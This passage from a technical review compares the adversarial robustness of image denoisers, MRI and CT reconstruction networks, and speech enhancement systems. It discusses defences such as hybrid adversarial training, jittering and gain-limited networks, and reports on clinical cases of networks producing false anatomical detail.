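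This supports the idea that much of the blind network's weakness comes from having to infer the noise strength. Applying HAT to a non-blind network would show how much of the smaller remaining weakness retraining can remove, but Yan and colleagues did not do this.

### Retraining without a fresh attack

Ning and colleagues (2023) report that a simpler method gave almost complete protection. They trained on equal numbers of attacked and ordinary noisy images, and the average loss under attack fell from 0.8 to 0.1 dB. They found no loss of quality on Gaussian noise, and in one example the retrained network left fewer artefacts than the original.

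They probably did not attack the retrained network. They say they generated the attacked test images on DnCNN and DnCNN-B, and their results also suggest this. The retrained network averages 29.7 dB on the attacked images and 29.6 dB on images with Gaussian noise, so the attack slightly improved its output. An attack computed on that network should have lowered its score. A small improvement is more likely with perturbations made for another network, especially if the retrained one has learned to remove them.

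It is also unclear whether retraining reduces performance on Gaussian noise. The retrained network reaches 29.6 dB, while the paper reports 29.8 dB for the ordinary DnCNN in one table and 30.4 dB in another. The experiment shows that a denoiser can learn to remove the kind of perturbation it was trained on, as do the experiments with typical-set samples and mixed noise strengths. It does not estimate how many other perturbations still make the denoiser fail.

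### Noise from real cameras

HAT had a much larger effect on non-adversarial noise. Yan and colleagues trained colour denoisers on clean photographs with added Gaussian noise and tested them on PolyU, CC and SIDD, three collections of real noisy photographs taken with digital cameras and smartphones at various sensitivity settings. For these tests, α was 2 and the training budget was again 5.

| Method | PolyU (dB) | CC (dB) | SIDD (dB) |
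|---|---|---|---|
| BM3D | 37.40 | 35.19 | 25.65 |
| Ordinary training | 35.86 | 33.56 | 27.20 |
| Attacked images only | 36.77 | 34.49 | 27.08 |
| HAT | 37.82 | 36.26 | 33.44 |
| Real noisy and clean pairs | | | 33.50 |

On SIDD, the error fell from about 11 grey levels with ordinary training to 5.4 with HAT. HAT used only the collection's clean pictures, but it nearly matched a network trained on real pairs of noisy and clean pictures from the same collection. Those pairs came from the small version of SIDD, so that network's 33.50 dB is not an upper limit on what real training data can achieve.

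The ordinary network scored worse than BM3D on PolyU and CC, even though such networks beat BM3D on Gaussian noise. This suggests that it had overfitted to the training noise. Judging by the earlier test with uniform noise, it probably relied on the noise being independent from pixel to pixel, not on its exact distribution. In finished camera pictures, processing steps such as filling in missing colours and compressing the file spread each error over neighbouring pixels. A network that relies on independence could mistake the resulting patches for part of the picture.

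The effect of computed perturbations also depends on how they are arranged across pixels, which may be why training against them helps with camera noise. Yan and colleagues argue that if a network can handle the worst noise near each image, it should also handle other noise of similar size. They also found that α values around 1 or 2 gave both the best protection against attack and the best results on real noise.

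However, protection against attack does not always improve results on real noise. In a separate test, training on attacked images alone protected a colour network almost as well as HAT, scoring 28.63 dB to HAT's 28.80 dB on 68 colour photographs at noise level 15 with an attack budget of 7. But on the real noise in SIDD, this training did no better than ordinary training and scored more than 6 dB below HAT.

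The two tests used different networks, as the SIDD networks were trained on stronger noise. Still, the gap suggests that HAT's second term, which keeps the output steady, helps more with removing real noise than exposure to attacks does. Replacing the computed perturbation in that term with a random one of the same size would show whether the attack is needed.

On SIDD, the ordinary network's average score varied across three training runs with a standard deviation of 0.70 dB, compared with 0.02 dB for HAT. On Gaussian noise, the ordinary colour network varied by only about 0.1 dB. Training on independent noise apparently does little to constrain the output on camera noise, and HAT's second term adds most of the missing constraint.

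Results on PolyU and CC began to worsen when the training budget exceeded 7 grey levels. Yan and colleagues suggest that large perturbations may concentrate on edges or texture, which makes them unlike natural noise.

Denoisers can also learn to handle a wider range of noise without an attack on every pixel. In *Robust Image Denoising through Adversarial Frequency Mixup*, Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2024) also argue that denoisers overfit to the noise in their training data. Their method mixes a noisy image with its own denoised version in the frequency domain. Because the two versions differ mainly in their noise, Ryou and colleagues explain, the mixture is in effect a new image with a different kind of noise. Adding these images to the training data made denoisers more robust to unfamiliar noise on several real-noise benchmarks. This fits the idea that ordinary training covers too few arrangements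 of noise, but the result is for natural noise and doesn't show resistance to direct attacks.

### Why the best denoiser under attack smooths more

A simple case shows how adding random noise in training could protect against a computed perturbation. Suppose clean pixel values, measured from mid-grey, follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 50, and the noise strength is 25. The denoiser's only parameter is a factor a, which multiplies every noisy value.

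Without an attack, the best factor is 50² / (50² + 25²) = 0.8. The output loses a fifth of the signal, an error of 10, and keeps four fifths of the noise, an error of 20. The combined error is √(10² + 20²), or about 22.4.

Now let an attacker add a perturbation with a root-mean-square size of 10 across many pixels. The most harmful choice follows the pattern of the existing error, so that the two add up directly:

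error under attack = √((1 − a)² × 50² + a² × 25²) + 10a

At a = 0.8 this is 22.4 + 8 = 30.4. The square root is at its minimum there, so reducing a slightly hardly changes it, while the last term shrinks in proportion to a. The best factor is therefore slightly smaller, 8/11 or about 0.73, which gives an error of 30.0 under attack and 22.7 without one.

A factor of 0.73 is also the best choice for purely random noise of strength 30.6, so the best denoiser under attack behaves as if the noise were stronger than it is. One can obtain this denoiser by jittering, which means adding extra random noise of strength 17.7 during training while keeping the clean image as the target. The total noise strength is then √(25² + 17.7²) = 30.6.

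Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, prove the general result. They consider clean signals that lie in a flat subspace and denoisers that are linear, with a symmetric matrix. In the limit of many dimensions, the best such denoiser projects the noisy signal onto the subspace and multiplies the result by

a = (s² − ρsσ / √(s² + σ² − ρ²)) / (s² + σ²)

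Here s is the standard deviation of the signal, σ the noise strength and ρ the budget, all counted per dimension of the subspace. The formula applies when ρ is smaller than s. The variance of the extra training noise that leads to the same denoiser is

(ρ²σ² + ρsσ √(s² + σ² − ρ²)) / (s² − ρ²)

With s = 50, σ = 25 and ρ = 10, this gives 312.5, the square of 17.7. The extra noise has to be stronger than the perturbation it guards against because random noise rarely lines up with the existing error.

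Counting the budget per dimension matters in practice because the projection removes whatever lies outside the subspace, so an attacker puts the whole perturbation inside it. If clean pictures filled only a quarter of the dimensions, a budget of 5 grey levels per dimension over the whole image would become 10 in the subspace.

If ρ is at least as large as s, the best factor is zero, because an attacker could cancel the signal completely. The safest output is then a blank image for every input. Krainovic and colleagues found that networks trained against attacks this large did start returning zero.

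In the example, lowering the gain from 0.80 to 0.73 reduces the error under attack by only 0.1 dB and raises the error on ordinary noise by 0.14 dB. The improvement under attack is small because the original denoiser has the same gain of 0.8 for every pattern. HAT's improvement of more than 1 dB suggests that ordinary training, by contrast, leaves DnCNN-B much more sensitive to some patterns than to others.

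### Jittering in trained networks

The theorem does not cover neural networks, so Krainovic and colleagues tested them directly. They trained small U-nets, convolutional networks that process an image at several resolutions, to denoise colour photographs from ImageNet. They fixed the noise strength at 0.25, which is about 64 grey levels on a 0 to 255 scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training and jittering, and attacked each trained network separately with projected gradient ascent.

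Jittering protected the denoisers as well as adversarial training did, and the networks trained with it were more accurate on ordinary noise. Training took 3.0 GPU-hours with jittering, the same as ordinary training, while adversarial training with a three-step attack took 9.7. The main drawback was that jittering produced smoother pictures, especially when the jitter was strong enough to guard against large perturbations.

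Krainovic and colleagues trained networks with many amounts of jitter and, for each attack budget, chose the one with the lowest error under attack. The best amounts closely followed the theorem's formula. The formula needs a subspace dimension, but photographs have no exact one, so the researchers set it to 32,000 out of 49,152.

For weak jitter w of strength σ_w, an approximation shows what the extra noise does to a network:

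average of ‖f(y + w) − x‖² ≈ ‖f(y) − x‖² + σ_w² × (sum of squared derivatives of f)

Jittering thus acts as a penalty on the network's gains in all directions. Krainovic and colleagues also trained greyscale denoisers with this penalty instead of the extra noise. These networks were about as robust as the jittered ones and slightly less accurate, but their pictures were less smooth. Each pass through the training data took four times as long.

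Penalising large weights in the network was less effective than jittering, although the two methods are equivalent for the linear denoiser. A neural network can evidently have small weights and still be sensitive.

These results are direct evidence that high local gain makes the attacks work, whatever causes the gain. The networks were trained without computed perturbations, yet they withstood attacks as well as networks trained with them.

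They also seem to conflict with the weakness of DnCNN-B, which already trains on stronger noise. But jittering deliberately creates a mismatch. A network with a fixed setting learns to smooth for noise of strength 30.6, then applies that same smoothing to noise of strength 25. A blind network learns to recognise the strength of the noise, so it smooths for 25 when it receives 25. Jittering should therefore do little for a blind denoiser, except perhaps on noise weaker than the jitter itself. Krainovic and colleagues' denoising experiments do not test this prediction because they use fixed noise levels.

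Jittering helped less on tasks other than denoising. It made networks that remove blur or reconstruct magnetic resonance images from incomplete measurements more robust, but not as robust as adversarial training did. Theory suggests this is because blurring weakens some patterns more than others, so the best defence needs a different adjustment for each pattern, whereas jitter adds the same noise to all of them.

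### How strong were the test attacks?

Yan et al. and Krainovic et al. answer the basic objection to defences by computing new perturbations for each network they test. Their attacks might still be too weak, especially the five-step attack used by Yan et al.

Because HAT trains against a one-step attack, the network might learn to make that single gradient misleading without becoming less sensitive overall. Testing with a five-step attack guards against the crudest form of this failure.

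A simple check would be to apply perturbations computed on the ordinary network to the retrained one. An attack computed directly on the retrained network has more information, so it should do at least as much damage. If it did less, it would be failing to find the most damaging perturbations. Yan and colleagues do not report this comparison. Longer attacks from several random starting points would also help.

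Earlier work on image classifiers gives reason for such caution. According to Krainovic and colleagues, several groups found that training with added noise made classifiers more robust. When Carlini and Wagner re-examined one of these defences, they found that it improved robustness much less than adversarial training did. The jittering result for denoisers is better supported, because it is proved in the linear case and the trained networks followed the predicted noise levels. But no test can rule out a better attack, so some researchers build limits on the gain into the network itself.

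### Denoisers with a limit on their gain

A network's overall gain is at most the product of its layers' gains, so a designer can limit it by limiting the gain of each layer. Shukla and Nair tried the simplest approach, rescaling every layer of filters in DnCNN so that its largest gain was 1, and found that the network hardly removed any noise. This is probably because a layer whose largest gain is 1 still weakens most patterns, so little of the signal survives after many layers.

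Their own network has 30 layers of a different kind. Each layer receives the previous layer's output x and carries out three steps:

1. It mixes x with the noisy image y, forming (1 − t)x + ty, where t is a learned number between 0 and 1.
2. It applies a wavelet transform, which separates coarse structure from fine detail. It moves each fine-detail coefficient towards zero by a learned amount, sets the smallest to zero and reverses the transform.
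3. It applies learned filters, rescaled so that their largest gain stays just below 1 / (1 − t).

The second step never increases the distance between two images, because moving two numbers towards zero by the same amount cannot increase the difference between them. Filtering acts on each spatial frequency separately, so the exact gain of the filters in the third step can be computed. The first step multiplies a change in x by 1 − t, and the third increases it by a factor of less than 1 / (1 − t), so the change ends up smaller than it began.

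Shukla and Nair present this as a guarantee that no perturbation of the input can grow. But their proof covers only changes in x with y held fixed, and an attack on a noisy image changes y, which enters every layer.

With t = 0.5 and x starting out equal to y, for example, a change in y passes through the first layer's mixing step at full size, and the filters may then double it. Each later layer can add up to the size of the original change, so the limit on the gain after 30 layers is 31. The actual gain may be far lower, but the proof does not establish a limit of 1 for this kind of attack. The guarantee would hold if the filters' largest gain were 1 instead of 1 / (1 − t).

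The measurements are more encouraging. In the gradient test described earlier, Shukla and Nair's network was much more stable than DnCNN and Restormer, and in one example the difference image was almost blank. This is evidence of low gain along the patterns they tried. However, they present only a graph and example images, without PSNR values under attack, so the result can't be compared with those for HAT or jittering.

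The loss of accuracy is much clearer. The table gives average PSNR on Set12 in decibels. "Earlier contractive design" refers to D-FBS, a wavelet-based network whose maximum gain is 1.

| Denoiser | σ = 15 | σ = 25 | σ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy input | 24.61 | 20.17 | 14.15 |
| DnCNN with every layer rescaled | 25.67 | 21.34 | 15.75 |
| Earlier contractive design | 30.41 | 28.23 | 24.53 |
| Shukla and Nair | 31.43 | 28.71 | 25.19 |
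| Restormer | 32.69 | 30.13 | 26.15 |
| DnCNN | 32.82 | 30.32 | 26.54 |

Shukla and Nair's network improves on the earlier design by 0.5 to 1 dB but remains 1.4 to 1.6 dB below DnCNN, whereas HAT reduced accuracy by about 0.3 dB. On the standard set of 68 greyscale photographs at σ = 25, the new network reaches 27.82 dB, below the 28.57 dB that Zhang and colleagues reported for BM3D, so limiting the gain loses more accuracy than DnCNN originally added over that classical method.

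Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, as the earlier example of a pixel that is either +50 or −50 shows. At noise strength 25, the ideal denoiser has a gain of up to 4 and an error of 13.1. If the gain may not exceed 1, the best denoiser leaves noisy values between −50 and +50 unchanged and clips the rest to those limits. It removes the noise that pushes a value outwards but keeps nearly all the noise that pushes it inwards. Its error is 25 / √2, or 17.7, which is 2.6 dB worse than the ideal.

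The contractive network does fall further behind DnCNN on pictures full of sharp edges, which involve a similar choice. On Urban100, a set of city scenes, it trails by 2.4 dB at σ = 25, compared with about 1.1 dB on the 68 photographs.

The limit on the gain may not explain the whole difference. Shukla and Nair's network and the rescaled DnCNN both have tightly controlled layers, yet they differ by almost 6 dB at σ = 15, so how a designer controls the gain matters a great deal. A better design might further reduce the loss in denoising performance.

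In plug-and-play restoration, a less accurate denoiser can give a better result, because a network that amplifies small errors can make the iterations diverge. When Shukla and Nair removed a sparse random blur from 68 colour photographs this way, their denoiser reached 28.40 dB and DnCNN reached 27.11 dB. The measurement y stays fixed and only x changes between iterations, so this setting is closer to the one their proof covers than an attack on a noisy picture is.

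## Learned and classical methods attacked side by side in medical imaging and speech

Attacks on photographs show how much worse a denoising network does on adversarial noise than on random noise. They don't show whether a classical method would have done better, because BM3D was tested only on perturbations made for a network. In medical imaging, one research group attacked networks and a classical method with the same procedure, and some of the networks were at least as robust. But the group's networks reconstruct scans from incomplete measurements, which is a different task from denoising.

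### What a scanner does not measure

An MRI scanner records an image's spatial frequencies, known as k-space, and a CT scanner records X-ray projections from many directions. A complete recording takes time, and in CT it also takes radiation, so scanners often record only part of the data and leave the rest to software. The model is

y = Ax + e

where x is the image, e the noise and A a matrix with fewer rows than columns. In one of the MRI tests below, 17,178 measurements have to determine 102,400 pixels.

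Some patterns, which form the kernel of A, have no effect on the measurements because A maps them to zero. *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* notes that such measurements generally do not determine a unique image, even without noise. The software has to choose one using assumptions about what images look like.

Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, show how this leads to instability. Suppose that two images x and x′ have measurements that differ by at most η, and that a method recovers both images with an error below η. Its gain between the two sets of measurements is then at least

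(‖x − x′‖ − 2η) / η

If the images are 100 apart and η is 1, the gain is at least 98. In denoising, A is the identity matrix, so two images that are 100 apart also have measurements that are 100 apart, and the same argument does not show that the gain exceeds 1. An unstable reconstruction network is therefore not in itself evidence that denoisers are unstable.

### Severe artefacts from tiny perturbations

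The dispute began with Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, which appeared in *PNAS* in 2020. They tested six published networks, four for MRI and two for CT. Their attack searches for a change r to the image that maximises

½ ‖f(y + Ar) − p‖² − (λ/2) ‖r‖²

where p is either the clean image or the network's normal output. The second term discourages large changes but sets no fixed budget.

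The researchers saved perturbations of increasing size for Deep MRI, a network trained on heart scans. The largest made the output almost unrecognisable, which a clinician would notice, but even the smallest, which was invisible in the input, produced artefacts that looked like plausible anatomy. In the output of AUTOMAP, another MRI network, a small heart symbol that the researchers had drawn into a brain scan gradually disappeared. A third MRI network also produced misleading artefacts, and a CT network called Med 50 was moderately unstable.

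Antun and colleagues also checked whether the networks preserved small added details, such as card symbols and text. Deep MRI reproduced them well despite its sensitivity to tiny perturbations. Ell 50, a CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses, lost them completely. They observe that networks that are very stable in one of these tests tend to be very unstable in the other. This makes sense because a network has to respond to small changes in the data to show small details.

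The evidence is mainly example images, without average errors under attack. Antun and colleagues ran a classical method on the same perturbed data, and it was barely affected. However, they had computed the perturbations for the networks, so, as in the BM3D test, the classical method itself was never attacked. They still took the result as proof that the networks, not the reconstruction problem, were at fault.

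### Attacking both kinds of method

In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Genzel, Macdonald and März trained more than 25 networks and attacked each one, along with total-variation (TV) minimisation, a standard classical method. Among the images that fit the measurements to within the noise level, TV minimisation chooses the one with the smallest total difference between neighbouring pixels. For suitable images and measurements, theory guarantees that its error is at most a constant times the size of the noise.

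For each method, they searched for the perturbation of a given size that maximised the reconstruction error. They ran projected gradient descent from several random starting points and kept the worst result. TV minimisation is an iterative algorithm, so they computed its gradient by treating a limited number of iterations as the layers of a network.

The table gives the average error at the highest noise level in each of four settings. Error is a percentage of the image's size, and noise is a percentage of the measurements' size. "U-net" is a network that cleans up a crude reconstruction. ItNet alternates between a U-net and a step that brings the image back into closer agreement with the measurements.

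| Data | Noise level | TV, Gaussian | TV, attacked | U-net, Gaussian | U-net, attacked | ItNet, Gaussian | ItNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional signals | 6% | 9.7 | 17.2 | 7.7 | 18.3 | 5.3 | 16.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 10% | 34.2 | 50.9 | 12.4 | 25.1 | 7.3 | 18.1 |
| Ellipses, MRI measurements | 8% | 5.5 | 20.7 | 3.7 | 20.4 | 2.5 | 19.0 |
| Real knee scans, MRI measurements | 2.5% | 8.7 | 13.0 | 8.3 | 9.8 | 7.2 | 9.2 |

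In every setting, Genzel and colleagues found a network that was at least as robust as TV minimisation. The advantage is clear for the digits and the knee scans, but for the one-dimensional signals it is much smaller than the variation between test signals.

This does not hold for every network or noise level. On the ellipses, the plain U-net did slightly worse than TV minimisation at every noise level except the highest. TV minimisation also beat ItNet, by 2.5 to 2.8 per cent, when there was only 0.5 per cent computed noise. This fits Lerma Pineda and Petersen's view that networks offer stability when noise is substantial, but not near-perfect recovery when there is hardly any.

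The comparison probably doesn't favour the networks. Genzel and colleagues gave TV minimisation the best setting for each noise level, while each network had to handle a range of levels. In some experiments, they also ran far fewer attack steps on TV minimisation than on the networks, for example 250 instead of 1,000 on the ellipses. A longer attack might have damaged TV minimisation more.

Genzel and colleagues also tested perturbations computed for one method on other methods. At 8 per cent noise, the attack on ItNet produced false ellipses, and TV minimisation produced them too when given the same perturbed measurements. They conclude that the attack had put real evidence for an ellipse into the measurements. The earlier example of a faint line hidden in a noisy sky works the same way. Perturbations computed for TV minimisation did not transfer to the networks.

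The choice of measurements also mattered. For the main knee test, Genzel and colleagues sampled k-space along lines through its centre. When they switched to the parallel lines of the original fastMRI challenge, a public competition in MRI reconstruction, both TV minimisation and a network produced line-shaped artefacts under attack. The challenge pattern contains more data, about 23 per cent of k-space instead of 17, but it measures some image features very poorly, which can make both kinds of method fragile.

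### Training without noise

Genzel and colleagues trace at least part of the instability in earlier studies to training on noiseless data. In MRI this can easily happen by accident:

1. Engineers take a complete scan, which contains some noise.
2. They compute the training image from it, so the noise becomes part of the "clean" image.
3. They discard most of the measurements to imitate a faster scan.

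The remaining measurements fit the training image exactly, so a network can learn a rule that is very accurate for exact data but unstable for anything else. Researchers who study inverse problems call this kind of mistake an inverse crime.

Genzel and colleagues made their networks more robust by adding Gaussian noise to the training measurements, varying its strength from example to example. They trained ItNet on handwritten digits with and without this noise, and the version trained without it failed abruptly at about 15 per cent adversarial noise. In a CT test with only 1 per cent adversarial noise, a U-net trained without added noise amplified distortions that were almost invisible in its input, while the version trained with noise did much better.

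AUTOMAP, one of Antun and colleagues' networks, does not fit this diagnosis. Genzel and colleagues write that the earlier networks do not seem to have been trained with noise, but Antun and colleagues say AUTOMAP was trained on brain images with white noise added to the measurements, and it still failed. Its training noise may have been too weak, or its design may be at fault, although Genzel and colleagues' most similar network withstood attacks. Retraining AUTOMAP with several strengths of noise would help decide between these explanations.

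Added noise is probably only a partial cure in MRI, since adversarial training protected Krainovic and colleagues' MRI networks better.

### How far the results conflict

The studies of scans and photographs reach different conclusions partly because they measure different things.

| Study | What the attack changes | Limit on the change | Measure of damage | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antun and colleagues | Noiseless measurements | A penalty on size | Mostly visual inspection | Classical method given the network's perturbations |
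| Genzel and colleagues | Noiseless measurements | Up to 2.5% of the measurements for knee scans, 8% for ellipses | Error relative to the image | TV minimisation under its own attack |
| Yan and colleagues | Photographs with Gaussian noise | 3 to 7 grey levels | PSNR | The same network on Gaussian noise |

The budgets are similar in size. For a photograph with a root-mean-square pixel value of 130, changes of 3 to 7 grey levels are 2.3 to 5.4 per cent of that value.

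The amount of damage is similar too. ItNet's error on the ellipses rose from 1.5 per cent without noise to 19.0 per cent with 8 per cent computed noise. If each change is measured as a share of its own signal, the triangle inequality used earlier puts the gain at no less than (19.0 − 1.5) / 8, or about 2.2. The minimum for knee scans is about 0.8. For the photograph denoiser DnCNN-B, the minimums ranged from 0.9 to 1.5. Yan and colleagues call such a network vulnerable, while Genzel and colleagues call theirs robust because TV minimisation did no better.

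The robust network, ItNet, can look worse when losses are measured in decibels. On the ellipses, it fell almost 18 dB, from 44.89 dB with Gaussian noise to 27.13 dB with computed noise of the same strength. TV minimisation fell from 37.91 to 26.37 dB. DnCNN-B never lost more than 7.4 dB. ItNet's loss is large partly because it removes random noise from these simple pictures almost perfectly. On the knee scans, it lost only about 2 dB.

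The measurements are compatible. Yan and colleagues and Genzel and colleagues both found that networks do much worse on computed noise than on random noise, and Genzel and colleagues also showed that a respected classical method has the same weakness. That result makes it harder to maintain Antun and colleagues' broader claim that instability comes from the networks and not from the problem being solved, although some published networks were clearly fragile.

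Genzel and colleagues suggest that training with Gaussian noise seems to be enough to make networks resist other kinds of noise, including computed perturbations. But photograph denoisers always train with Gaussian noise, and many still amplify perturbations. This is likely because some training noise prevents the extreme failures of networks trained on exact data but leaves a more moderate sensitivity. Jittering reduces this sensitivity further by training the denoiser on more noise than it will face.

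TV minimisation is also a tougher rival in denoising than in reconstruction. With a fixed setting λ, TV denoising outputs the image x that minimises

½ ‖x − y‖² + λ TV(x)

where TV(x) is the total difference between neighbouring pixels. Because TV is a convex function, the outputs f(y) and f(y′) for any two noisy images satisfy

‖f(y) − f(y′)‖² ≤ (f(y) − f(y′)) · (y − y′)

The gain of TV denoising can therefore never exceed 1, so a denoising network with a gain above 1 is more sensitive. The network might still have a smaller total error under a weak attack, because its output is more accurate without one. None of these studies attacked DnCNN and TV denoising on the same photographs to compare their total errors. The proof does not apply when measurements are incomplete, and in Genzel and colleagues' test on the ellipses, TV minimisation had a gain of at least 2.5.

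### Later studies of MRI and CT

*Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, 2021) reports a second side-by-side test. According to the review *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI*, the study found that a classical method was also sensitive to small perturbations and that the networks were more robust. These results support those of Genzel and colleagues.

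Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, see no consensus yet. They read the 2021 result as contradicting Genzel and colleagues, who describe TV minimisation as provably robust. The contradiction is smaller than it seems, because even if the error is provably at most a constant times the noise, a large constant allows considerable damage. Genzel and colleagues measured such damage themselves.

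Gottschling and colleagues argue mathematically that instability can extend beyond isolated inputs. Suppose a continuous method accurately recovers an image x′ and every image near some x, and the measurements of x and x′ are almost the same. The method is then unstable over a whole ball of measurements. Random noise therefore has some chance of landing in that ball, but the theorem does not show that this chance is large, and in high dimensions it can be extremely small.

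Buğday and colleagues tried to make MRI networks insert a short white line in the middle of a scan and leave the rest unchanged, rather than make the error as large as possible. They changed only the real part of each k-space value, by at most one millionth, over 150 steps. They attacked pretrained versions of a U-net and of E2E-VarNet, which repeatedly corrects its image against the measurements.

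The table gives the average PSNR between the original and perturbed versions of each scan. The "before" column uses a simple inverse Fourier transform instead of the network.

| Network and scans | Before the network (dB) | After the network (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| U-net, single-coil knee | 55.6 | 34.2 |
| U-net, multi-coil knee | 50.4 | 28.5 |
| U-net, multi-coil brain | 61.7 | 26.0 |
| E2E-VarNet, multi-coil knee | 50.7 | 31.7 |
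| E2E-VarNet, multi-coil brain | 60.1 | 41.7 |

The differences range from 18 to 36 dB. Relative to the brightness of the picture, the change typically grew by a factor of 8 to 60. These gains are much larger than those estimated for DnCNN-B or for Genzel and colleagues' networks.

The attack was less precise than intended. For the U-net on brain scans, the average change in the output was 76 per cent of the size of the image, far more than a short line would cause. Buğday and colleagues report distortions well beyond the target area, including false folds in the brain and changes to the shape of the knee joint.

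These networks may have the weakness that Genzel and colleagues identified. The fastMRI challenge makes its fast scans by discarding data from complete ones, so a network trained on them without extra noise would have learned from exact measurements. Buğday and colleagues did not test versions trained with added noise or attack a classical method.

TV minimisation was also used as a possible way to detect attacks, since an unusually large difference between the network's image and the classical one might reveal an attack. But PSNR and two other standard measures gave almost the same range of values for attacked and normal scans, so none was a reliable test.

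Buğday and colleagues also conclude that ordinary noise could easily cause such false structures. Their experiment does not establish this, because it tested only computed perturbations, not ordinary noise. Genzel and colleagues tested random noise of the same strength as their attacks, and it did far less harm to their networks.

An attack can also shift a scanner's sampling path instead of altering the data it records. *On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization (2025)* computes the shifts that increase reconstruction error most and trains networks on them to prepare the networks for the milder deviations in real scanners.

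The evidence for CT is thinner. Antun and colleagues' CT networks and Genzel and colleagues' CT test both deal with scans taken from few directions, which leave parts of the image unmeasured. A low-dose scan can keep all the directions but use weaker X-rays, which makes the task much closer to pure denoising. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that assesses image quality to help choose scan settings, not one that removes noise.

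### Making a speech denoiser output another sentence

Speech enhancement is closer to image denoising, because the recording contains the whole signal plus noise. In *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025) used full access to the networks to try to make them output a different sentence from the one in the recording.

The attack worked on the spectrogram, which describes the strength and phase of each frequency at each moment. It added a perturbation to a noisy recording of one sentence and adjusted it over 150 steps to bring the system's output closer to a clean recording of another sentence. A model of human hearing estimated where the original sound would hide the perturbation. The attack also limited the perturbation's total energy.

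They compared three systems built around the same type of network:

- The direct system outputs the clean spectrogram itself.
- The mask system outputs a factor for each point of the spectrogram and multiplies the input by it.
- The diffusion system starts from the recording with extra random noise and removes the noise in 25 steps, adding a little fresh noise at each step.

The table gives averages for 100 pairs of sentences. Word error rate compares a transcript of the output with the attacker's sentence, so a low value means the attack succeeded. Loudness is the level of the perturbation relative to the noisy recording.

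| System | Word error rate, no limits | Loudness, no limits | Word error rate, with limits | Loudness, with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.02 | +2.9 dB | 0.20 | −12.9 dB |
| Mask | | | 0.23 | −12.9 dB |
| Diffusion | 0.47 | +11.0 dB | 0.80 | −7.9 dB |

Without limits on the perturbation, the direct system produced the attacker's sentence almost perfectly, but the perturbation was louder than the recording. The system still produced most of the attacker's words when the perturbation was limited. At −12.9 dB, the perturbation had about 23 per cent of the recording's amplitude, a much larger share than in the attacks on scans and photographs.

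The perturbation was probably audible too, because the limits in the table allow it to exceed the estimated hearing threshold by 20 dB. When Makarov and colleagues allowed no excess, the attack on the direct system failed, and the word error rate rose to 1.37. The attack also failed when they kept the 20 dB allowance but reduced the energy limit until the perturbation was 32.5 dB below the recording. These results show that an attacker can replace the content of speech, but not that the attacker can do so unnoticed.

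The mask system was only slightly harder to attack, even though it can only rescale and shift the phase of what is already in the recording. The real and imaginary parts of its mask each lie between −2 and 2, so it can amplify any point of the spectrogram by a factor of at most 2.8. The attack can still work because the perturbation also changes the mask, which can strengthen some parts of the original sound and suppress others. Limiting the mask's values therefore does not limit how large the change in the output can be relative to the change in the input.

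The diffusion system resisted much better, partly because of its randomness. When Makarov and colleagues fixed the random noise in advance, the word error rate of the unlimited attack fell from 0.47 to 0.27. The rate also fell, to 0.22, with 15 steps instead of 25, and rose to 0.57 with 35 steps.

A stronger attack might narrow the gap, for example by averaging the gradient over many random runs before each change to the perturbation, or by using more than 150 attack steps. The diffusion system did better than the direct one even with the noise fixed, so randomness doesn't fully explain the gap. The diffusion system's long chain of steps may make it more stable, or may only make an effective perturbation harder to find.

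Makarov and colleagues did not attack a classical speech filter. They argue that traditional methods are hardly expressive enough to turn one sentence into another. This is plausible, but speech research still lacks the kind of side-by-side test that changed the discussion in medical imaging.

### Failures in real products and the access an attack needs

None of these attacks targeted a commercial scanner, hearing aid or telephone system. However, a product already used in hospitals has produced a comparable error without an attacker.

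Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI*, describe a 30-year-old man who had an MRI scan of a painful hip. The hospital took one set of images conventionally and another with Deep Resolve Boost, a Siemens product that reconstructs faster scans with neural networks. The faster scan took 2 minutes 3 seconds instead of 3 minutes 3 seconds. At least 11 consecutive images from the faster scan showed cartilage separating from the bone and further cartilage damage, while the conventional scan showed a healthy joint.

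Bosbach and colleagues attribute the false damage to the software. Their comparison does not fully isolate the software's effect, because the two scans also differed in resolution, the number of repeated measurements and how much data the scanner skipped. Reconstructing the faster scan without the neural network would have separated the software's effect from those differences. This is also a single case, so it cannot be used to estimate how often such errors occur.

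Plausible errors are a particular concern because they can go unnoticed, according to Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration. Their paper, *Hallucinations in medical devices*, shows a CT image that a network reconstructed from reduced data. The image contains two loops of bowel that do not exist, an error that is apparent only by comparison with an image made from the full data. The streaks left by a conventional method are easier to recognise as errors. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* warns that false details become more likely as scanners skip more data to work faster.

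To attack an MRI product, someone would have to change the raw measurements after the scanner records them and before the software reconstructs the image. They would also need the network itself, many chances to run it, or a similar network whose perturbations transfer to it. A person with that much access to a hospital's systems could probably alter the finished image directly, which would be simpler.

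An attack on speech needs no access to a hospital, but it has other practical obstacles. Makarov and colleagues computed each perturbation for one complete recording, including its background noise. An attacker could do this for a stored voice message, but in a live conversation they would have to know the sound in advance. They would also need access to the network they were attacking, since inaudible speech perturbations hardly transfer between networks. Makarov and colleagues added their perturbations digitally, whereas a sound played in a room would first have to pass through a loudspeaker, the air and a microphone.

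## How the weakness compares with that of image classifiers

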